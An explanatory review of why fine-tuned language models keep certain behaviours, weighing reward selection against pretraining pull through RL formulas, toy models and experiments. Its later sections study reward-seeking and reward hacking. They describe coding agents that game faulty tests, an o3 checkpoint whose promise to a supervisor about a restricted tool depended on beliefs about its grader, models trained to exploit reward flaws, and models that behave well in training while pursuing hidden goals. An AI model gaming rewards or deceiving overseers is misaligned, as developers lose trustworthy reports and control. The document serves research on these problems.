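# Reward and pretraining data as explanations of what fine-tuned language models keep

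## What it means for a fine-tuned model to keep a behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. Fine-tuning is any later training that changes the base model's behaviour, using examples or reward. The chat assistants and coding agents in everyday use are fine-tuned models.

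Fine-tuning gives a model many habits that its developers wanted, but it also leaves in place or strengthens habits that nobody asked for, such as flattery or needless apology. Researchers disagree about why these habits persist. One explanation, reward selection, is that a behaviour stays because it, or something tied to it, earned more reward than the alternatives. The rival explanation, pretraining pull, is that a behaviour stays because the pretraining data had made it likely, or easy to return to. A third view is that the answer depends on how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

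### One prompt through the training stages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simple example. After the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a page of quiz questions is a likely piece of text. The model may well have learned that Paris is the capital, but the bare prompt does not make an answer the most likely continuation.

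The same base model behaves differently when the question appears in a transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant. A helpful reply is then the probable continuation, even without fine-tuning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version of this technique, in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible answers to a prompt. A behaviour's prior is its probability in the base model, before fine-tuning. Most behaviours cover many answers (naming Paris covers "Paris.", "It is Paris" and thousands of other strings), so the prior is the sum of their probabilities. The prior also depends on the prompt, so a claim that a behaviour is rare in a base model means little without a stated prompt. For example, naming Paris has a lower prior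 after the bare question than inside the transcript.

Base models are also trained on more than ordinary web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data that deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. The base model had therefore been trained on assistant-like text before fine-tuning began. For the larger model, the work before fine-tuning took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and fine-tuning took about nine days.

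In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. The objective is still next-token prediction, but usually only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. After training on enough question-and-answer pairs, a model asked for the capital of France will probably reply "The capital of France is Paris." and stop there instead of adding a question about Germany. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples in 2022, and the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million two years later.

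In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several answers, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scored ones more likely. In RL from human feedback, people compare answers in pairs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single score. In the standard version, its prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly, and if they differ by 2, it predicts that the higher-scored answer will win about 88 percent of comparisons. Suppose that the model now replies sometimes with "Paris." and sometimes with "Paris, which lies on the Seine." If the raters preferred the answer with the river, training makes answers that mention the river more common.

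*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, and a policy trained only to maximise its score may exploit its errors. Developers therefore usually add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. The training program computes the penalty by comparing, token by token, the log-probabilities that the two models assign to text the policy has just produced. The penalty is large where the policy gives high probability to answers that were very unlikely under the reference model. The reference is most often the SFT model, so the penalty protects the base model's behaviours only to the extent that they survived SFT.

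No human judgement is needed to check an answer about the capital of France. A short program can look for the word "Paris" and return 1 or 0. RL with verifiable rewards applies such checks mostly to mathematics and to code, where the program runs the model's solution against tests. The remark about the Seine does not affect the reward, so training can reinforce it along with the correct answer it accompanies. Automatic checks are also harder to exploit than a learned score, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the RL stage of Olmo 3 as one of the runs without the penalty. For such models, an advocate of pretraining pull cannot use the penalty to explain why the policy stays near its starting point and needs another explanation, such as which answers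 the model is able to sample in the first place.

If the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, their scores do not differ, so they give the training step no direction. Many teams therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Pass@k, a common measure of what a model can solve, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has about an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred. Pass@1 and pass@100 can therefore differ greatly for the same model.

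Actual recipes combine these stages in different ways. The main Olmo 3 models go through SFT, then a form of preference training that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, then RL. Ettinger and colleagues also released models trained with RL directly from the base model, so researchers could study how pretraining data affects the outcome.

### Three cases of "kept"

In the simplest case, a behaviour is common in the base model and stays common after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by Anthropic, used phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Human writers often use such phrases. This kind of persistence is weak evidence for either explanation. The behaviour may have persisted only because nothing discouraged it, but reward could also have prevented a decline that would otherwise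 have occurred.

Other behaviours are rare in the base model and become common after fine-tuning. Lambert says that RL with verifiable rewards takes behaviours that would work only "sparingly" in the base model and makes them robust. This change in frequency does need a cause, which must be fine-tuning, but it is unclear how fine-tuning produced it. The reward may have favoured the behaviour itself or something that tends to occur with it. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed the kind of speaker the model imitates, and the behaviour may be typical of the new speaker.

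The hardest case is a behaviour that nobody observed before fine-tuning. Here "kept" can only mean that the behaviour arose during fine-tuning and lasted to the end. A behaviour may also go unobserved because too few samples were drawn. Zero occurrences in 1,000 samples are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and an RL run may draw far more samples than that. If the rate is effectively zero, RL cannot reinforce the behaviour until some intermediate behaviour makes it more likely, whereas SFT can introduce it directly through examples. The evidence on how much fine-tuning can add is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, and Donoway and colleagues, who found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

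Probability is only one measure of how close a behaviour is. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) looked at closeness in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They added small random changes to the weights, with no further training, and counted how often a change improved the model's score on a task. The share of helpful changes rose steadily with model size. When they tried thousands of such changes, kept the best 50 and let the resulting models vote on each answer, the combined answers mostly matched or beat those from standard RL methods for the same amount of training computation. If that is right, a behaviour that seldom or never appears in a model's samples may still be only a very small change in the weights away. The result needs some discounting because part of the gain came from better formatting of answers, some of the RL baselines gave one answer per question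 while the new method combined fifty, and the trend with size came from models that already had instruction tuning.

### Three questions about one behaviour

Someone who says that a model does something "because of RL" could be explaining where the behaviour came from, why it occurs as often as it does, or how it extends to prompts unlike those in training. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Lambert discusses an "elicitation" view, on which fine-tuning draws out and amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already had. This view attributes the origin of those behaviours to pretraining, but reward can still determine which ones are amplified and by how much. Lambert expects the view to hold mainly for light fine-tuning and less well for the heavy RL now used on frontier models.

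A hypothetical example shows where the two explanations differ. Suppose a base model apologises in 4 out of 100 answers when given an assistant transcript in which nothing has gone wrong. After SFT and RL from human feedback, it apologises in 30 out of 100.

An advocate of reward selection would say that the RL run produced the habit of apologising. On this view, apologising was one of many things the base model did occasionally, and the run made it a habit because the raters liked humble answers. With different raters, the same base model would have acquired a different habit. An advocate of pretraining pull would reply that the habit existed before the run. Support forums and customer-service transcripts are full of helpers who begin by apologising, and fine-tuning only gave the model the role of a helper.

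The figure of 30 in 100 also has two possible explanations. Under reward selection, it arose because answers with an apology scored slightly higher than similar answers without one, or because apologies tended to accompany something else that the raters valued, such as a restatement of the user's problem. Under pretraining pull, it reflects how often people apologise in the kind of text that the model now imitates. Fine-tuning may have left the apologies in place because they made no difference to the reward.

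The two explanations predict different behaviour when the model repairs software overnight with no user present, a situation its training never covered. If reward taught the model to apologise for any reported error, apologies should appear in the log each time a test fails, even though nobody is there to receive them. If the model is imitating a service worker, apologies should become rare, since technicians' logs seldom contain them, and should return when a disappointed customer writes in. Each prediction depends heavily on a further guess, either about which feature of the situation reward tied the apology to or about which speaker the model imitates.

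Real cases are harder to sort out. In 2023 a user asked Claude 2.1 a routine technical question, how to kill all Python processes on a server, and the model apologised and declined to advise on "harming processes". Lambert warns against blaming the training method, since the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model also shaped the result. More recently, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then reversed itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute the initial "No" to a strong bias towards that answer on simple arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the model was trying to combine two conflicting pictures of the assistant, one that answers "No" to such questions and one that is knowledgeable. This doesn't explain where the bias came from or why the model apologised.

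### Two senses of "attractor"

Both camps sometimes call a persistent behaviour an attractor, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a pattern that training converges to from different starting points. For example, if five base models apologise at rates between 1 and 20 percent, and the same RL treatment brings them all to about 30 percent, then apologising at that rate is an attractor of the treatment.

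"Attractor" can also mean a pattern that a model returns to once the pressure that moved it away has stopped. Suppose developers train the apologetic model on curt examples until it apologises in only 2 percent of its answers, then train it further on material that neither favours nor discourages apologies. If the rate climbs again, the old pattern is an attractor in this sense. A rise to 4 percent, the base model's rate, would suggest a pull from pretraining, while a rise to 30 percent would suggest that the habit from the earlier fine-tuning had survived the curt training. A model cannot drift back once its weights stop changing, so any test of return on the same prompts requires further training, which may exert a pressure of its own.

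A pattern can be an attractor in the sense that different models converge on it, or in the sense that it persists after the reward ends, and it can be one without being the other. For example, RL might bring every base model to the same rate of apology, but that rate might fall as soon as the reward ended. Convergence also does not establish that the reward selected the pattern, because different base models learn from much the same text, and the convergence may be partly due to that shared data.

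## How prior probability and reward combine

The optimal policy for RL with a KL penalty has an exact formula, which multiplies a term for how probable each answer was before RL by a term for how much reward the answer earns. Because the formula includes both factors, advocates of either explanation can accept it. They disagree about which term usually dominates and how closely real training follows the formula.

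### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, q(y) the probability that the new policy gives to it, and r(y) its reward. RL with a KL penalty looks for the q that maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

The left sum is the average reward, the right sum is the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

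*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy can raise one answer only by lowering others. At the optimum no such transfer helps, which means that a little extra probability is worth the same on every answer. That worth is r(y) − β ln[q(y)/p(y)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives ln q(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β + another constant, or

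q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts from its old probability and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also proves that no other policy does as well. Any other policy falls short of the best score by β times its KL divergence from this q.

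The examples below assume that RL starts directly from the base model, so that p is the base model's prior.

Suppose the base model answers a request straight away 90 percent of the time (behaviour A) and restates the user's problem first 10 percent of the time (behaviour B), and B earns 1 more unit of reward than A. At β = 1, the formula multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e, about 2.72. B's weight is then 0.27 and A's is 0.9, so B ends up at about 23 percent. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and B ends up above 99.9 percent. The two behaviours are equally likely when B's reward exceeds A's by β ln 9, or about 2.2β.

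Whether the prior or the reward dominates therefore depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β. The effect of a given β also depends on the base model. In Dymetman's version of the calculation, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, a model that is right 10 percent of the time reaches 90 percent at β = 0.23, while a model that starts at 50 percent gets there at β = 0.45.

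The prior enters through its logarithm, so a small reward advantage can offset a very low prior. A behaviour with a prior of one in a million becomes as likely as all other behaviours combined once its reward is 13.8β higher than theirs. At β = 0.05, that is a difference of only 0.69.

When two answers earn the same reward, the prior alone determines their relative probability, so they keep their base-model ratio at any β. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, where the three correct ones have base probabilities of 10, 22 and 18 percent. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of the two wrong answers also approach zero, and those of the correct answers approach 20, 44 and 36 percent, which keeps their original proportions. An advocate of pretraining pull can point out that most features of an answer, such as its tone, length and order of steps, don't affect the score from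 a checker that returns only 1 or 0.

The formula for single answers also applies to a whole behaviour if all its answers earn the same reward. Otherwise, the highest-reward answers affect the result more than the average reward does. Suppose two behaviours are equally common before fine-tuning. One always earns 0.5, and the other earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Their average rewards are the same, but at the optimum with β = 0.1, the second behaviour is about 74 times as common as the first.

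### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, and this interpretation has shaped much of the later argument. Bayesian inference multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results so they sum to one. In the formula, the reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the fit to the evidence.

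Their appendix makes this literal by introducing a yes-or-no event whose probability of "yes", given a text, is exp(r). If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy at β = 1 is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Some advocates of pretraining pull treat fine-tuning in general as conditioning of this kind.

The Bayesian reading does not by itself favour the prior. With a small β, the "evidence" can outweigh almost any prior, as it did for the behaviour that started at 10 percent and ended above 99.9 percent. Korbak and colleagues make the stronger claim that this kind of training succeeds because it stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They argue that RL without the KL penalty degenerates, whereas methods that match a target distribution without RL work well. That argument is harder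 to defend in its original form now that reasoning models have been trained successfully without the penalty, although those models often lose diversity.

Korbak and colleagues attribute the danger to the reward objective. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie, even when the reward perfectly captures what people want. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the penalty as only opposing this pressure and needing careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that the probabilities of outcomes become proportional to their rewards. Under that objective, with no KL penalty, the prior would not affect the ideal result.

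With right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, many policies usually tie for the highest score. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over thousands of correct answers. Because the objective doesn't distinguish between them, the result depends on where training started and the path it followed.

### Training as a process

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. For simplicity, suppose that each behaviour has its own logit and that training can measure average rewards exactly.

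Under a method known as natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for how much it changes the probabilities, the policy then follows

rate of change of q(y) = q(y) × [r(y) − r̄]

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The bracket is the advantage of y. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe the same equation, the replicator equation, as a standard model of how strategies spread in an evolving population. Strategies that do better than average grow and the others shrink.

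The equation's solution after training for a time t is that q(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp(t r(y)), which is the formula from the penalised problem with t in place of 1/β. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the step-by-step version, in which the starting policy is multiplied by a factor for the value accumulated over all the steps so far. A short run without a penalty therefore ends at the same distribution as a long run with a strong penalty. The two also seem close in practice, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL distance. Even without a penalty, the prior still affects the model's outputs unless the run is long enough.

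Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. The natural method raises each logit at a rate equal to the advantage (up to a shift common to all logits, which has no effect). The ordinary method raises it at a rate equal to the advantage times the behaviour's current probability. Hennes and colleagues derive this extra factor, and so do Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. The effect is large when the best behaviour is rare, as in a new example with three behaviours and an average reward of 0.448:

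| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Logit rate, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | +0.152 | +0.091 |
| B | 1% | 1.0 | +0.552 | +0.006 |
| C | 39% | 0.2 | −0.248 | −0.097 |

The natural gradient raises B's logit 3.6 times as fast as A's, while the ordinary gradient raises A's logit more than 16 times as fast as B's. Under the ordinary gradient, B's probability falls at first because its logit rises too slowly to keep up with A's.

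Solving the equations for this example shows that B overtakes A after about 10 units of training time under the replicator equation. Under the ordinary gradient, B first falls to about 0.3 percent while A rises to 99 percent, and B catches up only after about 1,000 units. A researcher examining the second run would therefore find almost only A, the most common good behaviour, at 500 units, and almost only B, the best-rewarded behaviour, at 2,000.

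Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually vanishes. That favours reward selection, but only if training continues long enough and uses exact gradients. Their other result favours the prior. Among behaviours that share the highest reward, the ordinary gradient keeps increasing the share of the initially more common ones relative to the rest, while the natural gradient leaves their ratios unchanged. Suppose A and B both earn 1 and start at 60 and 30 percent, and C earns 0 and starts at 10 percent. By the time C falls to 1 percent, A and B are at 66 and 33 percent under the natural gradient, and at about 79 and 20 percent under the ordinary gradient. The same mechanism could partly explain why, in some experiments, RL settles on a common answer format that is less accurate than a rarer one.

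Hennes and colleagues show that the extra factor can do harm in practice. In a repeated coin-matching game, an opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then, the ordinary gradient had made tails so improbable that the player took a long time to recover it. With a third action that always lost, the player's accumulated losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. A method equivalent to the replicator equation kept them constant. These were tiny games with fully observed rewards, so they demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how large the effect is in a language model.

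### Answers that training never samples

The equations so far average over every possible answer. In a real run, the model learns only from the answers it samples. A behaviour with a prior of one in a million has about a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 samples and a 63 percent chance in a million. The main RL runs of Barzdukas and colleagues drew at most 128,000 answers (500 steps, with 32 prompts a step and eight answers to each). Runs at large developers may draw far more, but the number of possible answers is larger still.

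The formula for the best policy does not show this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the formula requires the reference model to give some probability to every answer the new policy might give. Language models usually meet this condition because they give every token some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. A specific answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 10 percent, has a probability of one in 10 to the power of 100. Training cannot compute the optimum over all possible answers, so it approximates the optimum from samples.

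In the formula, a one-in-a-million behaviour needs a reward advantage of only 13.8β to reach half of all answers. But a run of 100,000 samples will probably never include that behaviour, so training gives it no push, however large its reward would have been. Advocates of pretraining pull can use this to explain the pull in models trained without a KL penalty. When the model does draw a rare answer, the ordinary gradient pushes its logit by nearly the full advantage, and the factor of q(y) in the averaged equation reflects how rarely that happens. Natural gradient in effect divides by this factor, which doesn't help with an answer the model never draws.

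Chance also matters. If ten teams repeated the same run with different random seeds, about one of them would see the rare behaviour, and reward might then make it common in that model alone. Neither the reward function nor the pretraining data would explain the difference between that model and the other nine.

The limit can loosen during training because priors change. Suppose the base model shows some broader habit, such as checking its work, in one in a thousand answers. The rare behaviour occurs only in those answers, and in only one in a thousand of them. If reward raises the broader habit to 50 percent, the rare behaviour's probability rises from one in a million to one in 2,000. Another 100,000 samples would then contain about 50 cases. Reward can make a rare behaviour easier to sample in this way, but only if each step towards it is likely enough to be sampled and earns some reward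 itself.

### Traits that rise without earning reward

A behaviour can become common even if no rater or checker ever valued it. Let f(y) be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as an apology, and 0 if it does not. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Under the reweighting formula, the logarithm of q(y) changes at the rate r(y) − r̄ as λ grows. Multiplying by q(y) and f(y) and adding up over all answers gives

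rate of change of the average of f = average of (f × r) − (average of f) × (average of r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the trait with reward under the current policy. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in better-rewarded answers and less common if it tends to occur in worse-rewarded ones, whether or not it caused the reward.

The example of restating the user's problem shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that of every 100 answers from the base model, 10 restate the problem, and three of those also apologise. Of the other 90, only one apologises. The reward is 1 for restating and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer apologises. As before, restating rises to 23 percent at β = 1 and above 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. The rate of apology rises from 4 percent in the base model to about 8 percent at β = 1 and almost 30 percent at β = 0.1.

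This reproduces the rise from 4 to 30 percent in the earlier hypothetical case of the apologetic model, even though no rater likes apologies. It counts as reward selection under the definition used here because apology was tied to something that earned reward, but the tie came from the base model. With different pretraining data, restating might have occurred with bullet points or the user's first name, and the same reward would have made those traits more common instead.

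The calculation also puts a ceiling on how often the model apologises. Apologising does not affect the reward, so the share of apologies among restating answers stays at three in ten. If a model trained this way apologised in 60 percent of its answers, there would have to be another cause, perhaps a hidden reward for apologising or a difference between real training and the formula. Researchers could check this by measuring how often the trait appears at each reward level before and after training.

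The base model supplies only the initial correlations. As training shifts the policy, the covariances also change, so a trait can rise and then fall. In the three-behaviour example, A's share grows under the replicator equation while the average reward is below 0.6, peaks at about 83 percent, and then shrinks. The early trend in a training curve can therefore be the opposite of the later one.

The covariance rule holds exactly for natural policy gradient, with training time in place of λ. The ordinary gradient can violate it, because it gives extra weight to answers that are already common. For example, behaviour B in the table has a positive covariance with reward, but its share falls at first.

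### What the formulas leave out

A real model may be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of three, that count as correct when the last token matches the first. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. Suppose the model chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one. To be right every time, it must pair each middle token with only one first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. When the penalty is weak, reward favours this kind of narrow policy over one that preserves the base model's variety but makes mistakes. Dymetman presents the extension to large language models as a qualitative prediction, and those models are far more flexible than the one in this example. If the prediction is right, answers with equal rewards will not keep the probability ratios they had in the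 base model, contrary to the formula.

The equations also treat each behaviour's reward as fixed. But a model may get better at a behaviour with practice, so the behaviour's reward can rise during the run. A clumsy method with room to improve might then overtake one that starts out better. Predicting whether it will requires knowing how quickly the model learns each method, which the prior and initial reward don't show.

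The formulas' most serious omission is how training on one prompt affects answers to others. They describe a single prompt, or an average over the training prompts, as if each behaviour could be adjusted separately. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also changes answers that were never scored.

Barzdukas and colleagues illustrated this with a small open model, Gemma 3 1B. They used SFT to teach it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two named characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After SFT, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then ran RL only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

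Alice took over almost completely. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on questions labelled B, although the underlying questions were identical. In a 27-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy rose from 46 to 92 percent on A and fell from 44 percent to zero on B. Training on label B instead reversed the result, and Bob took over.

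No B-labelled question appeared in the RL run, so reward can't have selected refusal there directly. Reward selected correct answers under the label A, which were linked to the name Alice, and Alice was linked to refusal under the label B. This is the covariance result applied across prompts. The researchers planted these connections and made them unusually clean, so the experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. In an ordinary model, the connections would come from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, and nobody would have a list of them.

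Gan and Isola offer less contrived evidence that behaviours share weights. They ranked 500 of their random weight changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and the rankings agreed less in larger models. Reward did not determine the direction of these changes, so RL updates may have different side effects.

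## The case that reward decides what is kept

When an answer scores well, an RL update strengthens the computation that produced it. Advocates of reward selection therefore explain a surviving behaviour by tracing it back to a reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a "cognitive pattern", meaning any computation that influences a model's actions, gains influence to the extent that the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. Its main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that tries to write correct code will fail them and earn less reward than an agent that tries to pass every test, even though the developers wanted the first agent.

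The essay accepts that reward acts only on behaviours a model samples. It suggests that this is why many current models finish RL without certain tricks that would have earned more reward.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The claim that reward shapes a model is different from the claim that the model seeks reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, separated the two in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which describes reward as chiselling grooves into a network. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computation active at that moment is something like "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up", so the reward strengthens that computation. If nothing in the robot's network represented the reward, training had no reward-directed computation to strengthen. The trained robot might then ignore a button that delivered reward directly,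 even if it could predict what the button did.

Turner's argument relied partly on agents not knowing about reward early in RL. He has since accepted that language models are different, because pretraining teaches them what reward is before RL begins. Reasoning about reward can therefore appear in the first RL samples, and training can strengthen it like any other reasoning. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a broader objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a wide range of RL algorithms.

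Both sides of this dispute trace a trained model's behaviour to reward, so both are compatible with reward selection. They disagree about what the model will do when earning reward and doing the task require different behaviour.

Reward alone often cannot settle that question. In the coding example, a model could earn the maximum reward by aiming at reward, by seeking reward so that its developers will deploy it and it can pursue an unrelated long-term goal, or by following a collection of narrow habits that together cover the training tasks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these models could behave identically in training and very differently in deployment. To predict which one will emerge, an advocate of reward selection has to use something besides reward, such as which kind of reasoning was more common at the start or which is simpler for a network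 to represent.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to study when training will favour reasoning about reward. It hypothesises that more varied RL makes such reasoning more likely to take over.

The model sorts attempts at a task into two kinds. In reward-seeking attempts, the language model reasons about how the task is graded and acts on its conclusions. In all other attempts, it uses methods suited to that particular task. Let p be the share of reward-seeking attempts, a their average reward, and b the average reward of the others. The overall average is

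R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If training follows the ordinary gradient, the logit of p rises at the rate p(1 − p)(a − b). Reward-seeking grows only while a exceeds b, and grows very slowly while it is rare.

Practice also raises a and b, each in proportion to the share of attempts that use that method, so at first b rises while a hardly moves. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large advantage and the task-specific method improves slowly. It can also win from an even start if it improves fast enough once the model begins to use it.

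When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one can affect its behavior in the others. Considering what a grader will reward may help with any graded task, whereas a trick for one puzzle may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking transfers and task-specific skill does not, training in each environment raises p in all the others, but b has to improve separately in each.

Suppose a starts at 0.6 and b at 0.3 in every environment, everything learns at the same basic rate, and one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking. In a single environment, b overtakes a while p is still about one in 1,000. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and neither skill transfers at all, reward-seeking needs about 1,200 environments to become the majority before b catches up. If it starts at one in 10,000, it needs about 12,000.

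*Physics of RL* reports the same kind of trade-off. As the prior rises, the number of environments needed falls in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. The pattern also appeared in simulations where environments differed in their starting skills and in how similar they were. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking earns a higher reward on average than task-specific skill and transfers at least as well.

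The argument depends heavily on these assumptions. A model that has learned exactly what a grader rewards still has to write the program, so reward-seeking may depend on the same skills it competes with in the toy model. One commenter on the post argued that training might then improve the task skill without ever rewarding the extra reasoning. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models with known differences in skill.

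The prior also matters more in the toy model than the slogan "reward decides" suggests. With a fixed set of environments, a tenfold drop in the prior can determine whether reward-seeking takes over.

### Signs of reward-seeking in a real training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The paper uses several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

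The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two copies wrote list comprehensions. This comparison shows whose preference the code follows, whereas an increase in a single copy might have meant only that the documents had made comprehensions more salient.

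The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap between those two stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the late checkpoint kept that promise depended heavily on whether the documents described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task.

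To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and to a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's judgement that this model had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly.

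In the o3 run, beliefs about the grader came to affect behaviour more, which is good evidence that RL can do more than build up separate task habits. The measure does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because a model that follows the grader to protect some other goal would score the same. The study also did not compare narrow RL with broad RL, so it does not test the main hypothesis of *Physics of RL*.

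### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a clearer example of reward changing a specific habit. Starting with GPT-5.1 (released in November 2025), OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples users had reported, including "sensible little goblin" and the claim that "ovens are filthy little goblins."

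*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly connected to what the conversation needs. It warns that raw frequency cannot identify a tic without a comparison to text written for a similar purpose and audience. For example, mentions of goblins are normal in advice about a fantasy game but rare in cooking guides.

OpenAI first measured the habit after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed some uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. After GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

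A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that the metaphors were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed ChatGPT to act as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

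OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a broad internet trend, because if the models had picked up "goblin" from such a trend, the word should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The concentration is weaker evidence against an association learned in pretraining. A base model that had learned to associate nerdy people with goblins would also mention goblins more often under the Nerdy instructions, even if no reward had ever favoured the word. OpenAI says that the instructions partly explain the style.

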